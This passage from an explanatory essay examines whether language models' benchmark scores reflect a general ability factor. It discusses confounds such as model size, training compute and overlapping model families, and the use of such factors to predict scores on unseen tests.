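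Spearman's single capacity and Thomson's hundred abilities thus lead to nearly the same table of correlations. Krakauer distinguishes g as a statistical regularity, which both men could accept, from g as a cause, which Thomson's theory denies. Giving more tests or testing more models would measure the regularity better but wouldn't show what causes it.

Language models' test scores may also correlate for a reason that Epoch AI calls "contingent". Each ability may take separate work to improve, but customers want models that can do many things, so a developer with more money will improve more abilities. Skill in law and skill in programming would then correlate across models even if the tests had no abilities in common and training on one never helped with the other. Under the "deep" alternative, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and improving it improves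 performance on them all.

Epoch AI considers the current evidence inconclusive and proposes finding an unusual test that developers have not prepared for and checking whether scores on it follow the general dimension. Finding such a test is difficult because outsiders do not know what was in the training data. Researchers who can train models could run a more direct test by training one on a single skill and measuring whether its scores on unrelated tests also rise.

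### Models as a population

Psychologists usually treat the people they test as independent members of a population, an assumption that fits language models badly. Many leaderboard entries are further-trained, merged or compressed versions of a few base models, and Hardy and colleagues warn that counting them separately makes results look more precise than they are. A hundred slightly altered copies of one model add little information beyond the original. Burnell and colleagues' sample was less repetitive, but OpenAI and Cohere made 17 of its 29 models.

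Ilić and Gignac tried to address this problem and got similar results with samples of 2,415, 1,599 and 591 models. But they made the smallest sample by comparing models' names and sizes, and two descendants of the same base model can have very different names, so the sample may still include related models. Even models without a common ancestor have usually learned from much of the same internet text. Krakauer adds that developers know the popular tests and try to improve their models' scores on them.

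Differences in scale can make two tests correlate across all models even if their scores are unrelated among models of similar size. Suppose half the models are small and half are large, and the large ones score 20 points higher on average on each test. Within each half, the scores are unrelated and have a standard deviation of 5 points. Each half's average is 10 points from the overall average, which adds 10² = 100 to each test's variance and to the covariance between the tests. The differences within the halves add 5² = 25 to the variances alone, so the tests correlate at 100 / 125 = 0.8 across all the models. A psychologist who tested five-year-olds and fifteen-year-olds together would find the same thing. Release dates have a similar effect, and Epoch AI cautions that correlations are higher for tests whose scores span many years, because models released years apart differ on almost any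 task.

Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the general factor is mostly a proxy for model size. He analysed the scores of 4,395 language models on 19 sets of questions, mostly about reasoning and language, and found one factor that accounted for 72% of the variance the tests share. When he used a statistical model that included size and a nonlinear rescaling of the scores, he instead found two large factors, which accounted for 41% and 36%.

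His results support a weaker conclusion. When he subtracted the score that size predicts for each set of questions, the average correlation fell only from 0.64 to 0.48. The dominant factor also disappeared when he rescaled the scores without adjusting for size, leaving the two largest factors with 41% and 37%, so the rescaling seems to have removed it rather than the adjustment for size. His method also allowed the factors to correlate with one another, so a general ability may remain in those correlations, as it may in Burnell and colleagues' study.

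The number of weights is also an incomplete measure of scale, because it doesn't reflect how much data a model was trained on. Ruan and colleagues estimated the total computation used in training and found that, within a family of models built in the same way, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of that computation (R² above 0.9). Families differed in how capable they became with the same amount of computation. The general factor may therefore largely measure how much training a model received and how efficient that training was, rather than a mental capacity.

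### Tests designed around human abilities

Ilić and Gignac first planned to fit a model with four broad abilities from a leading theory of human intelligence and a general ability above them. In the fitted model, two of the four abilities had negative variances, which are impossible, so they abandoned the plan and settled on one general factor. The correlations between tests show one reason for the failure. They had classified HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a short description, as a test of fluid reasoning. Across models, its scores correlated at only 0.45 with elementary mathematics, which they had also classified as fluid reasoning, but at 0.95 with a test they had classified under reading and writing.

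Personality questionnaires need the same check before anyone interprets a language model's answers. People who agree that they are talkative tend to disagree that they are quiet, so the two statements have loadings of opposite sign on a factor for extraversion. If some language models tend to agree with any statement and others do not, the two answers would correlate positively across models, and the first factor would measure this tendency instead of extraversion. The usual scoring would hide the problem because it reverses the second answer, which gives a model that agrees with both statements an average score for extraversion. An analyst can detect the problem by comparing the loadings for models with those for people.

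The meaning of the factors also depends on the choice of respondents. If an analyst creates a thousand respondents by telling one model to play a thousand characters, the correlations describe how that model portrays differences between people. Humanlike factors would then be evidence that the model has learned what people are like, but not that it has a personality with the same structure.

### Predicting scores without explaining answers

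Factors can be useful summaries even if they correspond to nothing inside a model. Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks into one index, which allows comparisons between models released so far apart in time that no single test suits both. It estimates each benchmark's difficulty from the scores of models tested on several benchmarks, and gives more credit for good results on harder ones. Such an index is reasonable because benchmark scores are correlated. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories.

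Ruan and colleagues used their components to predict scores on other tests. For a model from family f, trained with an amount of computation C, they assume

S ≈ θ_f log C + ν_f

σ⁻¹(E) ≈ βᵀS + α

S lists the model's values on the components, and θ_f and ν_f describe how the family turns computation into capability. E is the error rate on the new test, and σ⁻¹ converts it to log-odds, so that predicted error rates stay between 0 and 1. The weights β and the constant α are the same for all families, so small models from many families can help predict a large model's score. Using only models weaker than GPT-3.5, Ruan and colleagues accurately predicted how well GPT-4 would do on tasks that require acting as an agent.

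Kearns tested this approach by withholding each of his 19 sets of questions in turn and predicting the scores of the best fifth of models from those of the rest. The average squared error was 3.56 when he used only size, 1.47 with principal components and 1.16 with his own factors. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). Both predicted scores clearly better than size did, which is further evidence that the factors contain more than size.

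Principal component analysis normally requires every model to have scores on the same set of tests, but published results have many gaps. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) starts from a table with 76.7% of its scores missing and predicts any score for a model from that model's other available scores. This can save the cost of running a test, but predictions based on past models may fail for a model trained in a new way.

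None of these methods explains how a model produces an answer. One model may solve an arithmetic problem by calculating, while another has memorized the solution from its training data. Both answers get the same mark and so contribute equally to the models' factor scores. Kearns cites studies in which changing the names in arithmetic problems shifted scores drastically. Changing the questions can thus expose some differences that the factor scores don't show.

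Factors also describe how models differ, so they do not capture what all the models share. If every model in the sample could write grammatical English perfectly, scores on a grammar test would not vary and the test could not load on any factor, even if much of each network was devoted to grammar. Conversely, a factor that separates models well may not correspond to anything inside any one of them, since it may reflect only how much their developers spent. To connect the factors with mechanisms, Kearns suggests intervening on the parts of a network linked to a capability, which again requires access to the network's activations.
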